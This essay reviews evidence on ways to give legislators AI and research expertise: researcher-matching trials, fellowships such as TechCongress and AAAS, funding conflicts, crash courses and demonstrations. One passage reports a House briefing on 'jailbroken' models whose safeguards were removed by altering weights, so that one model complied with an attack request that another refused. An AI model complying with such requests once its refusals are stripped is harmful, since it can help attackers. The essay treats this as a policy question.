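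The survey results are also hard to reconcile with the changes in bills. Offices in the scheme were more likely to say that research helps them understand issues and that evidence should be a basis for policy decisions, both of which the team counted as conceptual use. The survey detected no difference in the value they placed on instrumental or tactical use. Yet the text of bills changed, and that is where one would expect to see those two uses. Perhaps a better understanding of the issues led to different bills. Staffers may also have added research language because they now had someone who could supply it, while their views on research hardly changed.

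Among researchers, the scheme prevented a decline in engagement with policymakers that occurred in the control group, but it did not increase engagement. Crowley and colleagues link the decline to the political climate, since many researchers at the time felt that science was under attack. Some control researchers may also have lost interest after volunteering to meet policymakers and getting a training course instead. The survey asked how often researchers had engaged with policymakers, so meetings that the project itself arranged could have kept the numbers up. Six months is too short to tell whether the researchers carried on once nobody was arranging meetings for them.

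The scheme's developers also designed the trial, so an independent repeat would be valuable, especially in another policy area. Researchers on child and family policy can often draw on years of studies of particular programmes, whereas a technical researcher who advises on AI may have to explain that the relevant evaluation is three months old and covers a model the company has already replaced.

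### The organisers became the experts

While the trial was running, Guillot-Wright and Oliver studied how the scheme worked in practice. For *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, they followed the project's work on child maltreatment, interviewed 17 people on the policy side, 23 researchers and five project staff, and sat in on 24 meetings between researchers and staffers. Both also co-wrote the trial paper, so they had no obvious reason to judge the scheme harshly.

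Participants generally liked the project. Researchers were pleasantly surprised by how much the staffers knew, and staffers were glad to get paywalled articles. But many staffers found the meetings confusing or overwhelming because too many researchers came. Some thought the project duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service, which already provides Congress with research. One researcher complained of preparing material that most people didn't want to discuss. The training also shrank as researchers ran out of time for it. The organisers replaced live online classes with recorded videos, which most researchers did not watch, according to one member of staff.

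The organisers hoped to get more evidence into policy, involve more researchers in it, and build relationships between researchers and staffers. Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no evidence of long-term relationships between the two groups. Instead, the project staff built relationships with them. The project staff had arranged the first meeting, introduced everyone and kept the conversation on track, so a staffer with another question would naturally email them. One researcher felt she had a relationship with the project team but wasn't confident about sending anything to the staffers herself. Researchers often didn't know what had happened to the material they supplied, and one wondered whether it "disappears into the ether of the Hill".

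This may be fine for a congressional office. Dealing with one person who knows which researcher to ask is easier than keeping up with dozens of researchers, and a single conversation may be enough to answer many questions. But it means that the change in the bills, if the scheme caused it, didn't depend on lasting collaboration between researchers and staffers, and a good go-between may have been enough.

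Guillot-Wright and Oliver also found that staffers' overall attitudes to evidence did not change, which seems at odds with the 7% increase in the survey. Interviews with 17 people could easily miss a shift that small, but the survey result is fragile, so there may have been no shift.

### Would an email do?

Face-to-face matching takes a lot of staff time, so members of the same team tried email instead. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested a scheme called SCOPE on state legislators who sat on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. They randomly assigned 3,034 legislators to receive emails and 1,016 to receive nothing. Over about a year, each legislator in the email group got up to 75 short messages, each with a link to a one- or two-page fact sheet. Every email came in the name of the researcher who had written the fact sheet,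 and recipients could reply with questions. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or a request to testify.

The team then searched the legislators' social media posts for about 200 research phrases. Legislators who received the emails published 24% more COVID-related posts containing these phrases. The absolute increase was small because about 70% of the legislators published no such posts. Scott and colleagues estimate that the emails led to 789 extra posts over 16 months, or roughly one for every four legislators.

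Posts that mentioned data or statistical analysis rose by 67%, and posts that used research-based concepts, such as risk factors, rose by 28%, but posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell. The abstract puts this fall at 31%, but the rate ratio of 0.31 in the results means a fall of 69%. The team did not check whether the posts were accurate, and a legislator can pick up a term like "risk factors" from a fact sheet without understanding the research any better.

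Nobody in the SCOPE trial was offered meetings alone, so it doesn't show that emails work as well as meetings. The fact sheets depended on the matching scheme, because people in the scheme's network wrote them and chose topics that congressional staffers had asked about. A project that only sent emails would need another way to find out what legislators wanted to know.

Another option is to train whole organisations. *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* describes a trial in six health policy agencies in Sydney, each starting a year-long programme on one of three randomly chosen dates. The programme included staff training, work with leaders and exchanges with researchers. Staff became more confident in their research skills, but they also reported more tactical use of research, which means using it to defend decisions already made. People who get better at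 finding research may use some of it this way.

The matching scheme has since moved to Texas, where the legislature meets for only 140 days every two years and typically receives 7,000 or more bills. Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues invited 68 offices, enrolled 21 and matched them with 45 researchers (*Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, 2024). The short session left little time for meetings or planning, so the organisers prepared material in advance. They put researchers into groups rather than one-to-one pairs and held the meetings by video because of the pandemic. Researchers who were too busy for a match could still answer occasional questions.

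Hoelscher and colleagues show that another team can run the scheme, but they report only surveys from before the matching began, so they can't show whether it worked. Those surveys do suggest a reason to try it, because legislators or their aides seem to want research but to get it from someone other than the people who produce it. They rated research 4.86 out of 5 for usefulness. When asked how much they relied on different sources, they gave researchers at local universities 3.14 and non-profit organisations and foundations 4.24.

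### Should organisers match people by career stage or by subject?

Oxford matches people at similar career stages and expects many of them to be paired with someone from a different field. The Texas organisers instead looked for researchers who worked on the legislator's priorities, lived or worked near the district, had enough time and had been active in the network. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly, so the choice depends on what the pairing is for.

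Suppose a machine learning researcher a few years out of a PhD meets an official at a similar career stage who works on farm subsidies. The researcher can explain how to tell a solid paper from a weak one, and the official can explain why a good idea may take a year to get a minister's approval. Neither has much to gain from the other's decisions, so they can be frank. This is an advantage in AI, where many experts work for companies with a stake in the rules. But if the official moves to a team writing rules on model testing, she will need advice from someone who tests models.

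Matching by subject suits an office with a decision to make, but a poor match then does more harm, as the researcher whose preparation went to waste in Congress found. Another researcher in the same project knew beforehand that she was a poor match for the office but still helped with the staffer's questions, so a mismatch need not ruin a meeting. Oxford gets some of the benefits of both approaches by pairing people by career stage and letting them choose group meetings by subject. Oxford's approach is probably the sensible default for a small AI scheme, unless an office already knows what it wants to ask.

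### Has anyone run a trial like this on AI?

No published randomised trial appears to have matched AI researchers with policymakers. The nearest thing is an email experiment from late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important as expert information*) worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others received factual information about AI, and a control group received background on the think tank. All the offices also received an invitation to a webinar.

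The researchers counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories increased it by 34%, and concludes that the two were equally effective. Whether the email stressed economic competition or ethics also made no difference.

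This experiment shows how to get a legislator's attention, but it didn't test what happens next. Nobody met a researcher, and a click doesn't show that the reader learned anything. Legislators have also heard much more about AI since 2021, so the same emails might work better or worse today.

Offices in well-resourced legislatures, with more staff and longer sessions, were much more likely to respond. If organisers of an AI matching scheme send out an open invitation and take whoever replies, they will probably fill it with offices that already have people to work on AI and mostly miss the offices that have nobody to ask.

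## What happens when a technical adviser works inside a policymaker's office?

In the congressional matching scheme, staffers mostly built relationships with the organisers, because the researchers worked elsewhere. A placement puts the researcher in the policymaker's office full time, usually for about a year. Staffers can ask the researcher technical questions in person, and the researcher can see whether and how the office uses the answers.

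When Travis Moore was legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, he had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill and could find nobody in Congress to answer the questions it raised. He went to a big technology company instead, which made him "deeply uncomfortable", he told Bordelon (2023) in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. That experience led him to found TechCongress. He modelled it on a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

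### From application to desk

TechCongress typically receives 200 to 300 applications per cycle, Moore says in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*. Applicants submit two essays and a technology policy memo, and those who pass an anonymous first review have two interviews. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes what happens to the people it selects:

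1. For three weeks they attend workshops on how Congress works, including floor procedure, committees and oversight letters. They also visit academics, campaign groups and technology companies to hear a range of views.
2. For the next three weeks they meet members' offices and committees to find a placement. TechCongress arranges interviews with offices that want a fellow and gives advice, but the fellow does most of the choosing.
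3. They then work much like ordinary staff, under the same ethics rules. In 2027 early-career fellows will serve until October and mid-career fellows until December, with short optional extensions.

TechCongress pays the fellow a stipend, so the office gets an adviser without paying a salary. Fellows don't always end up where they expected. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, but went to the office of the Speaker of the House.

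The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government for about 50 years, but in 2023 it assembled a group of AI fellows much faster than usual. At a dinner that July, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out to the AAAS chief executive that the class about to start had no focus on AI and the following one would not start until September 2024. AAAS agreed to add a "rapid response" cohort of six. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, interviewed on 15 August, was offered the job on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August, according to *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025).

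The six went to five senators' offices and the Senate Banking Committee. Not all were machine learning researchers; one came from a research centre on AI governance, and another had worked for Microsoft, Meta and the State Department. AAAS has continued the cohort. In 2024 it sent a neuroscientist to a Senate subcommittee that decides energy spending, according to UC Santa Cruz. It has since renamed the group the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and opened it to direct applications for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt University School of Medicine (2025).

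### What fellows do all day

The most detailed evidence on placements comes from *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, a programme evaluation that TechCongress commissioned in 2018. The evaluator, David Shorr, interviewed ten fellows from the first three classes and seven senior staffers who had supervised them, and asked the fellows which tools they had used to influence policy.

| Tool | Fellows who used it, out of 10 |
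|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 |
| Hearings | 6 |
| Meetings with visitors to the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioned studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

Letters are popular because they are fairly easy to learn to write and can put pressure on an agency or company without a new law. One fellow thought letters shamed the recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate. Bills take longer and are harder to write, so one fellow worked on amendments to bills that already had a decent chance of passing. Another phoned other offices to talk them out of technology proposals that seemed misguided, and sometimes succeeded. Searching the text of bills, as the matching trial did, would miss that contribution.

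Shorr interviewed five of the ten fellows in the third month of their placements, which probably makes bills look rarer than they would over a full year. TechCongress tells applicants that passing legislation during a fellowship is rare.

Fellows took on substantial work within about two months. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. When a colleague left after two months, another fellow took over the role until the office found a replacement. A third was soon ready to take meetings alone. He said that his colleagues were too busy to deliberately teach him anything, and that at first he probably made more work for them than he saved. He learned by watching them and taking on some of their tasks.

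Shorr's findings help explain how placements work, but they are weak evidence that placements improve policy. He says he wasn't looking for weaknesses as a typical programme evaluation would, and suggestions for changing how TechCongress operates went into a separate, confidential report. The sample was very small, and there was no comparison group of offices without a fellow. Supervisors had chosen to host the fellows and were getting their work for free, so they were likely to be pleased. The findings still include some complaints, including one from a fellow about offices where colleagues compete to do something the boss can take credit for.

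### What the fellow learns

One fellow arrived knowing almost nothing about policymaking and was unimpressed. People talked all day and seemed to have grand ideas but no ability to build anything. The fellow later realised that the talking was how staffers collected competing views of a complicated system and thought them through together before advising someone with the power to decide. Researchers can often settle a disagreement by running another experiment, but legislative staffers more often have to find out who will object to a proposal and whether those people would accept a different version.

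Fellows also have to learn what is practical. Another described the job as finding out what the member cares about, working out where the fellow's knowledge is relevant, and looking for something nobody else is doing. This usually draws on a small part of what the fellow knows. Supervisors also wanted fellows to bring their own ideas, since the office may not know that an opportunity exists.

An idea can be technically sound and still be a poor use of the office's time. One supervisor said fellows often lack a "political filter", meaning the habit of asking whether anyone would notice a change and whether people at home could understand it. Offices disagreed about how much politics a fellow should handle. One kept its fellows away from politically charged topics altogether, while a senior staffer elsewhere thought fellows had better political instincts than people gave them credit for.

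Advisers bring some of what they learn back into research. Serena Booth, a computer scientist in the AAAS cohort, later published a paper at a major machine learning conference arguing that strong consumer protection law is a defence for AI safety. Most machine learning researchers would be unlikely to approach AI safety through consumer law.

### What the office learns

Offices found fellows especially useful when companies visited. Some committee offices meet with lobbyists and invited experts almost constantly, and staff without technical training can struggle to tell a strong claim from a weak one. Fellows and supervisors told Shorr that it helped to have someone in the room who knew how the technology worked.

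Suppose a company tells an office that its software detects AI-generated videos with 99% accuracy. If 1,000 of a million videos are fake, and the software is wrong 1% of the time on both real and fake videos, it catches 990 fakes but also flags 9,990 real videos, so about nine in ten of its warnings are false. A technical adviser would know to ask how often the software flags real videos, and a staffer who hears that question can ask the next company the same thing.

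We don't know how often staffers pick up the habit. Shorr asked interviewees whether colleagues had come to understand the issues better, but he doesn't report how many had. The supervisors mostly praised what the fellow could do. One said their fellow had made the office "so much faster", a benefit that may disappear when the fellow leaves.

### Does it have to be an engineer?

One of the fellows with the most policy experience told Shorr that they succeeded because they were an activist, not because they were an engineer. By this they meant that they thought strategically and broke problems into pieces small enough to solve. On this view, engineers bring far more expertise than an office can use, and that expertise is worthless without a sense of what is practical.

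This is a fair warning to researchers who expect their knowledge to be persuasive on its own. But the fellow was both an engineer and an activist, and so can't easily know how the work would have gone without the engineering background. An activist who couldn't follow a company's technical answer would have been less useful in those office meetings. Shorr also notes that there aren't enough people with both backgrounds to fill a programme, and suggests including one or two in each class to help the others.

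Another fellow worried about being overconfident in fields he didn't know. He had disagreed with two other TechCongress fellows, one current and one former, about an issue well within his own expertise, and this made him more careful about issues outside it. His worry applies strongly to AI, because a non-technical office may treat its one technologist as an expert on all technology, but someone who has spent a career securing networks may know little about how to test a language model. The fellow may be the only person in the office who can tell when a question is outside their expertise, so they have to say when it is.

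### One bill from a blank page

Wagstaff spent 2023–24 as AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former astronaut. She had written many research papers and grant proposals but never a bill. She analysed other people's AI bills, met companies, constituents and federal agencies, and trained Kelly's staff to use AI in their work. Because of her NASA background, she also worked on space and aviation.

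Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI legislation, and Kelly gave feedback and set priorities. One idea was to teach the public what AI can and can't do. Lawyers had already got into trouble for citing cases in court filings that a chatbot had invented. Wagstaff and colleagues in Kelly's office developed that idea into the Consumers LEARN AI Act. The bill directed the Commerce Department to write a national strategy for AI literacy, run a multilingual public campaign, and give guidance on particular uses such as personal finance and health care. The US government already ran similar efforts on financial literacy.

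The team then needed a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly, ideally one on the Senate Commerce Committee. Some offices simply said no. One objected that Kelly wasn't on the committee, another was focused on a different AI topic, and another asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Senator Mike Rounds agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, near the end of Wagstaff's year. A companion bill followed in the House in September.

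Rounds's office was also hosting a fellow from the AAAS cohort. Wagstaff doesn't say whether that helped, but a cohort spread across several offices gives its members contacts in the other party.

Neither bill passed before that Congress ended. In May 2025, Kelly, Rounds and two other senators introduced a replacement, S.1699, which merged the bill with a similar one. It would create a five-year literacy campaign but drops the national strategy and provides no money. In July 2025 it was before the Commerce Committee, and *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) still gave its introduction as the latest step. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

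This is a success for one year's work by a newcomer. Wagstaff turned an idea into a bill with support from both parties, and the senators carried it on after she left. But the public hasn't yet learned anything about AI from it. The timescale isn't unusual. In nuclear policy, three successive fellows worked on the ADVANCE Act, and the last helped get it passed four years after the first helped draft it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Former Congressional Fellows talk about the Hill*.

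### How many offices have one?

TechCongress started with two fellows in 2016, had six in 2018 and aimed for 24 in 2023. In January 2026, 16 arrived in Washington, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists placements for 15 of them. Ten went to members' offices and five to committees. Nine of the 15 have AI among their listed issues. Congress has 535 voting members, so very few have a TechCongress fellow at any one time. The programme has placed nearly 140 people, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 30 of the first 130 became permanent congressional staff.

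Few of the 2026 fellows are AI researchers in the narrow sense. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* describes an engineer with machine learning experience who now works on export controls and semiconductors for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a product manager who led responsible AI work at GitHub. Others are cybersecurity engineers, consultants and a former weapons analyst. The programme has deliberately widened its definition of a technologist over the years, and Khan says that congressional offices were eager for people with unusual combinations of experience. This gives offices more choice, but an office that wants someone who has trained large models may not find one.

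Demand exceeds supply elsewhere too. Wagstaff counts 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so more than half the offices that want a free adviser can't get one. A funder who pays for more fellows will therefore have no trouble placing them.

### Who pays the adviser?

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) describes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its initial funder was Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Three senators who led on AI for the Senate majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI,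 had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would draw Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and other existing harms. She also thought that licensing would entrench the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who backed them.

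Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and denied that money motivated its work. However, in an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

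Screening applicants for their views may matter less than it seems, because a programme that one funder created out of concern about AI will probably attract people who share that concern anyway. This doesn't make the applicants wrong or dishonest, but an office that takes several advisers from the same network may hear the same priorities from all of them and mistake this for a consensus among experts.

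Senate offices answered that senators make their own decisions. Senator Martin Heinrich's office added that senior staff always supervised its fellow. Supervision offers some protection, but a senior staffer who took on a fellow because nobody in the office understood AI will have trouble checking the fellow's technical advice. Churchill had the same trouble checking Lindemann's. Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not identify a line in any bill that a fellow had changed to suit a funder. Most drafting happens in private, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that no fellow made such a change.

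Two months later Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35% of the funding for the AAAS cohort. Horizon had contributed $150,000. Mundie, who had proposed the cohort and helped raise the money, advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. AAAS said the companies had no influence over who became fellows or where they went.

Wagstaff's bill shows how hard it is to test for this kind of influence. As she describes it, the Consumers LEARN AI Act gave duties to the Commerce Department but none to AI companies, so the companies that helped fund her cohort had little reason to dislike it. But Kelly chose the idea from her list, nothing in her account suggests that a funder was involved, and an office with no outside money could easily have written the same bill.

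### Rules on funding

| Programme | Corporate money | Limit on one funder's share | Funders' role in choosing fellows or offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | Refuses it | 25% of the budget | None, it says |
| AAAS AI cohort, 2023–24 | About 35% from five AI companies | None reported | None for the companies, AAAS says |
| Horizon | Refuses it | None reported | None, Open Philanthropy says |

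TechCongress has the strictest published rules, set out in its *About Us*. Fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, which covers their partner's finances as well as their own. The programme took its first money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but Moore told Bordelon that it had since cut its ties to technology money. Moore also treats an applicant's wish to work only on AI as a warning sign. This makes single-issue campaigning less likely, but it may turn away some of the specialists that offices need.

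The criticism Horizon faced in 2023 was about a philanthropic funder, so its refusal of government and corporate money, which fundsforNGOs reports, doesn't answer it. Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. About 39% came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. More than half came through three organisations that mostly pass on other donors' money, so the filings don't show who originally gave it. Horizon has also given TechCongress $240,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, so the two programmes aren't entirely separate.

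A cap like TechCongress's seems the most useful of these rules, because it limits dependence on any one funder, whatever its motives. It would work better if offices also published who pays each fellow, as Skaggs suggested. But funding rules don't address the influence of a fellow's job prospects. TechCongress says about a third of its fellows go back to industry, mostly in policy roles, and a fellow who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to avoid upsetting it during the fellowship.

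Judging these schemes also means considering whom offices would ask if they had no fellow. Moore went to a technology company. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A fellow funded by a philanthropy is probably a better source than a company's lobbyist, particularly if the office knows about the funder and also asks someone else.

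Congress could avoid the problem by hiring its own experts. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, points out that fellows usually leave within a year or two. Congress has made a start at the Government Accountability Office, its investigative agency, where a technology team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100 since 2019. Kosar told Transformer that members could pay for more staff, but that voters often think Congress already has too many and few politicians want to argue with them.

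## What do lawmakers and staff learn from AI crash courses and demonstrations?

A fellow advises one office for a year and then usually leaves. Crash courses and demonstrations are meant to teach the people who stay. The best-known course for congressional staff, run by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), doesn't accept fellows because it wants permanent staff, according to HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*. These events last hours or days, so they can reach more offices than placements can. But organisers mostly report how many people came and what a few of them said afterwards. The best evidence that a short course can change officials' decisions comes from a statistics course in Pakistan.

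### Three days of lectures

Stanford ran a boot camp on cybersecurity in 2014 and its first on AI in 2019, and has held the AI course every year since 2022. Russell Wald, now executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that someone on the Intelligence Committee had said early on that raising staff from a three to a five out of ten in general knowledge would be a service to the nation. Stanford pays for flights and lodging. Wald won't hold the course in Washington because everyday problems, such as a child with a cold, would pull people away.

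Using travel disclosures, LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, counted 24 boot camp participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties. The August 2026 programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has biographies of 24 staffers, fewer than one for every twenty members of Congress. Only 11 biographies mention AI. The other participants work on subjects such as health, energy and appropriations, which fits Wald's view that AI now concerns far more than the technology committees.

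The 2026 course had 15 sessions, most of them an hour long, for a total of 15.5 hours. The first day covered the basics, including data, chips, safety and governance. The second covered health care, robotics, schools, government services and business, and the third covered science, energy, national security, law and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Participants also visited a robotics centre and a particle accelerator laboratory. On two mornings, HAI staff reviewed the main ideas and took questions at breakfast, for 45 minutes in total.

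In an hour, a staffer can learn what compute is, why training needs so much of it and which professor to call, but not how to judge whether a bill sets its compute threshold in the right place. Wald doesn't promise that much. He wants participants to understand what AI can and can't do, and thinks courses that have staffers build a model on their laptops are counterproductive. Getting from three to five is a sensible goal for three days. Participants receive a certificate for completing the course, but Stanford doesn't appear to have published any test of whether they reach that goal.

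Participants may also pass on what they learn. Zach Vega of the Senate Republican Policy Committee, who took part in 2026, writes weekly updates for other Senate staff.

### Seeing it happen

Demonstrations are shorter than crash courses and narrower in scope. Software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded the non-profit CivAI to show officials how criminals and propagandists could use AI. They use widely available tools to turn public information about a person, for instance from LinkedIn, into fake emails, recordings and news stories about them. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session for legislative staffers in Sacramento in 2025. Josh Lowenthal, a California assemblymember, let CivAI clone his voice and image and called the result "strikingly accurate". CivAI has also presented to federal standards officials, police and a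 group of lawmakers from several states.

In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risks, hosted research groups from 14 universities for interactive demonstrations in a House office building. According to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staffers tried tools that faked voices, designed viruses and gave false reports about drones.

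In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to a closed briefing by a counterterrorism research centre. The committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reproduces Politico's account. Members questioned models that no longer had their built-in safeguards. The researchers also described giving two models the same request for help with an attack. The model with safeguards refused and the other complied.

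That comparison is relevant to policy. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but someone with a copy of the weights can alter them so that the model stops refusing. A law that only required companies to put safeguards in their own products would do little about altered copies already in circulation. Representative Andy Ogles seems to have understood this, as he was struck by how easily anyone could get most of the tools.

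Members couldn't learn how much the tools would help a real attacker. They would have needed to know whether the answers were correct, which is hard to tell when an answer is fluent, and whether someone could have found the same information in a few hours with a search engine.

### Pins, string and house prices

Victoria Hopsø and Dag Svanæs, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had politicians do exercises instead. Before planning their three-hour workshop, they interviewed five AI experts and five young people with no computing background. All the young people knew that AI models undergo training, but only one could give any details. Most thought that an AI system for driving a car would also be good with language. In Hopsø and Svanæs, in *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians*, the resulting workshop has five exercises:

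1. Participants sort twelve tasks, such as playing chess, by how hard they are for people and for AI.
2. They fit a string to pins on a board to predict the price of a house.
3. They train a simple program to tell squares, circles and triangles apart.
4. They see how a hiring system that learns from a company's current employees can favour similar applicants.
5. They play people who might use AI to exploit leaked health records.

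The second exercise shows the difference between data and a model. Each pin is a house that has been sold, placed further right for a larger house and higher for a more expensive one. Participants stretch the string in a straight line as close to the pins as they can, then read off the price of a 150-square-metre house. Suppose there are five pins, with prices in millions of kroner:

| Size (m²) | Sale price (the pin) | Price on the string | Gap |
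|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 120 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| 140 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |

The string follows the formula price = 1 + 0.03 × size. One common way to judge the fit is to square each gap and add up the results, which gives 0.10. If someone keeps the string on the middle pin but tilts it to 0.035 per square metre, the total doubles to 0.20, so they should tilt it back. Training a large model works much the same way, but with billions of weights instead of two numbers.

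For a 150-square-metre house, the string gives 1 + 0.03 × 150 = 5.5 million kroner, although no house of that size is on the board. The pins are the data and the string is the model. If someone pulled out every pin, the string would still give 5.5 million. Likewise, if a company deleted the text it used to train a language model, the model would still work.

This matters for privacy law. Suppose the owner of the 140-square-metre house has the right to make the company delete the sale from its records. Removing the pin for that sale doesn't move the string. The prediction for 150 square metres rises to about 5.7 million only after someone refits the string to the other four pins. A politician who has done this can see why deleting a person's data may not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

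There is very little evidence that the workshop works. Hopsø and Svanæs tried it on three politicians, all male and aged 15 to 17, and interviewed them afterwards. One said that people on his side of politics often dismiss talk of bias, and that the workshop had shown why bias can occur. Another was surprised that he could train an AI system himself. The comments are encouraging, but the study had no test before or after the workshop and no comparison group. Hopsø and Svanæs acknowledge the small sample and plan a version for members of parliament, who are harder to recruit.

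### Pakistani officials and a statistics book

A much stronger study, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021), tested a course on econometrics, which uses statistics to work out what causes what. The researchers worked with the academy that trains Pakistan's elite civil servants and followed almost all the entrants from a single year. About 200 people a year enter this service, from some 15,000 who take the exam. The paper calls them deputy ministers, but they are career officials.

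In October 2020 each official chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to econometrics, and a self-help book. A lottery then decided which one they got, with a 60% chance of getting their choice if they had asked for econometrics and an 85% chance if they had asked for self-help. Mehmood and colleagues accounted for each person's choice, so they could separate the effect of the course from the effect of wanting it.

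Both groups wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and another 1,500 words on how they would apply it in their jobs. The best essays won prizes. Four months after the assignment, they met online. The winners gave presentations, and everyone watched a half-hour lecture by an author of their book and discussed it. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements.

| Outcome | Effect of the econometrics course |
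|---|---|
| Rating of quantitative evidence, out of 5 | About 1.5 points higher |
| Rating of qualitative evidence | No detected effect |
| Research methods exam | About 0.8 standard deviations higher |
| Public policy exam | About 0.5 standard deviations higher |
| Public money they would spend on a randomised trial | About 300% more |
| Payment for correlational data | Up to 50% less |
| Payment for a senior official's advice | No detected effect |

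An improvement of 0.8 standard deviations would move an average official ahead of nearly 80% of the comparison group. The exams are better evidence than the ratings because the academy set them as part of its normal programme. The book argues for randomised trials, so officials who praised such trials afterwards may have remembered what their teachers wanted to hear.

The researchers also asked officials to choose between computer laboratories for schools and treating pupils for parasitic worms, a choice that officials of similar rank faced at the time. The researchers recommended the computers to avoid hinting at the answer they expected. They then showed everyone the results of a randomised trial in which deworming raised earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. Support for deworming rose from 40% to 80% among officials who had taken the econometrics course, but hardly changed in the self-help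 group. The increase came from officials who had expected a smaller benefit than the trial found.

In slides with the same title, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report rare evidence that a course affected work outside the classroom. A year after the course, the trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for the policy with trial evidence in their official duties, and the amount they recommended tripled. Their recommendations on policies without such evidence didn't change.

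There are still reasons for caution. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) filed their registration more than two years after the first experiment began, so it can't show which outcomes they originally planned to report. The 2023 slides did not yet include results from a second experiment, on tax officers. The effects are surprisingly large for a book, two essays and an online meeting, and the researchers want replications before anyone applies the numbers elsewhere.

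### How far does this carry over to AI?

AI courses may be able to copy the teaching method more easily than they can match the size of its effects. The Pakistani officials wrote 3,000 words, and their marks could affect their next posting. Stanford can't grade a senator's legislative director, who spends most of the three-day course listening. But an AI course could ask each participant to write a page on how they would use the material in a bill or hearing they are already working on, and discuss the page with them a month later.

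The reasons for preferring a randomised trial will also stay useful for longer than any description of current AI agents, so a short AI course should spend more of its time on how to judge a claim. A staffer who has learned to ask "compared with what?" could have asked it at the House briefing, and can ask it again about next year's models.

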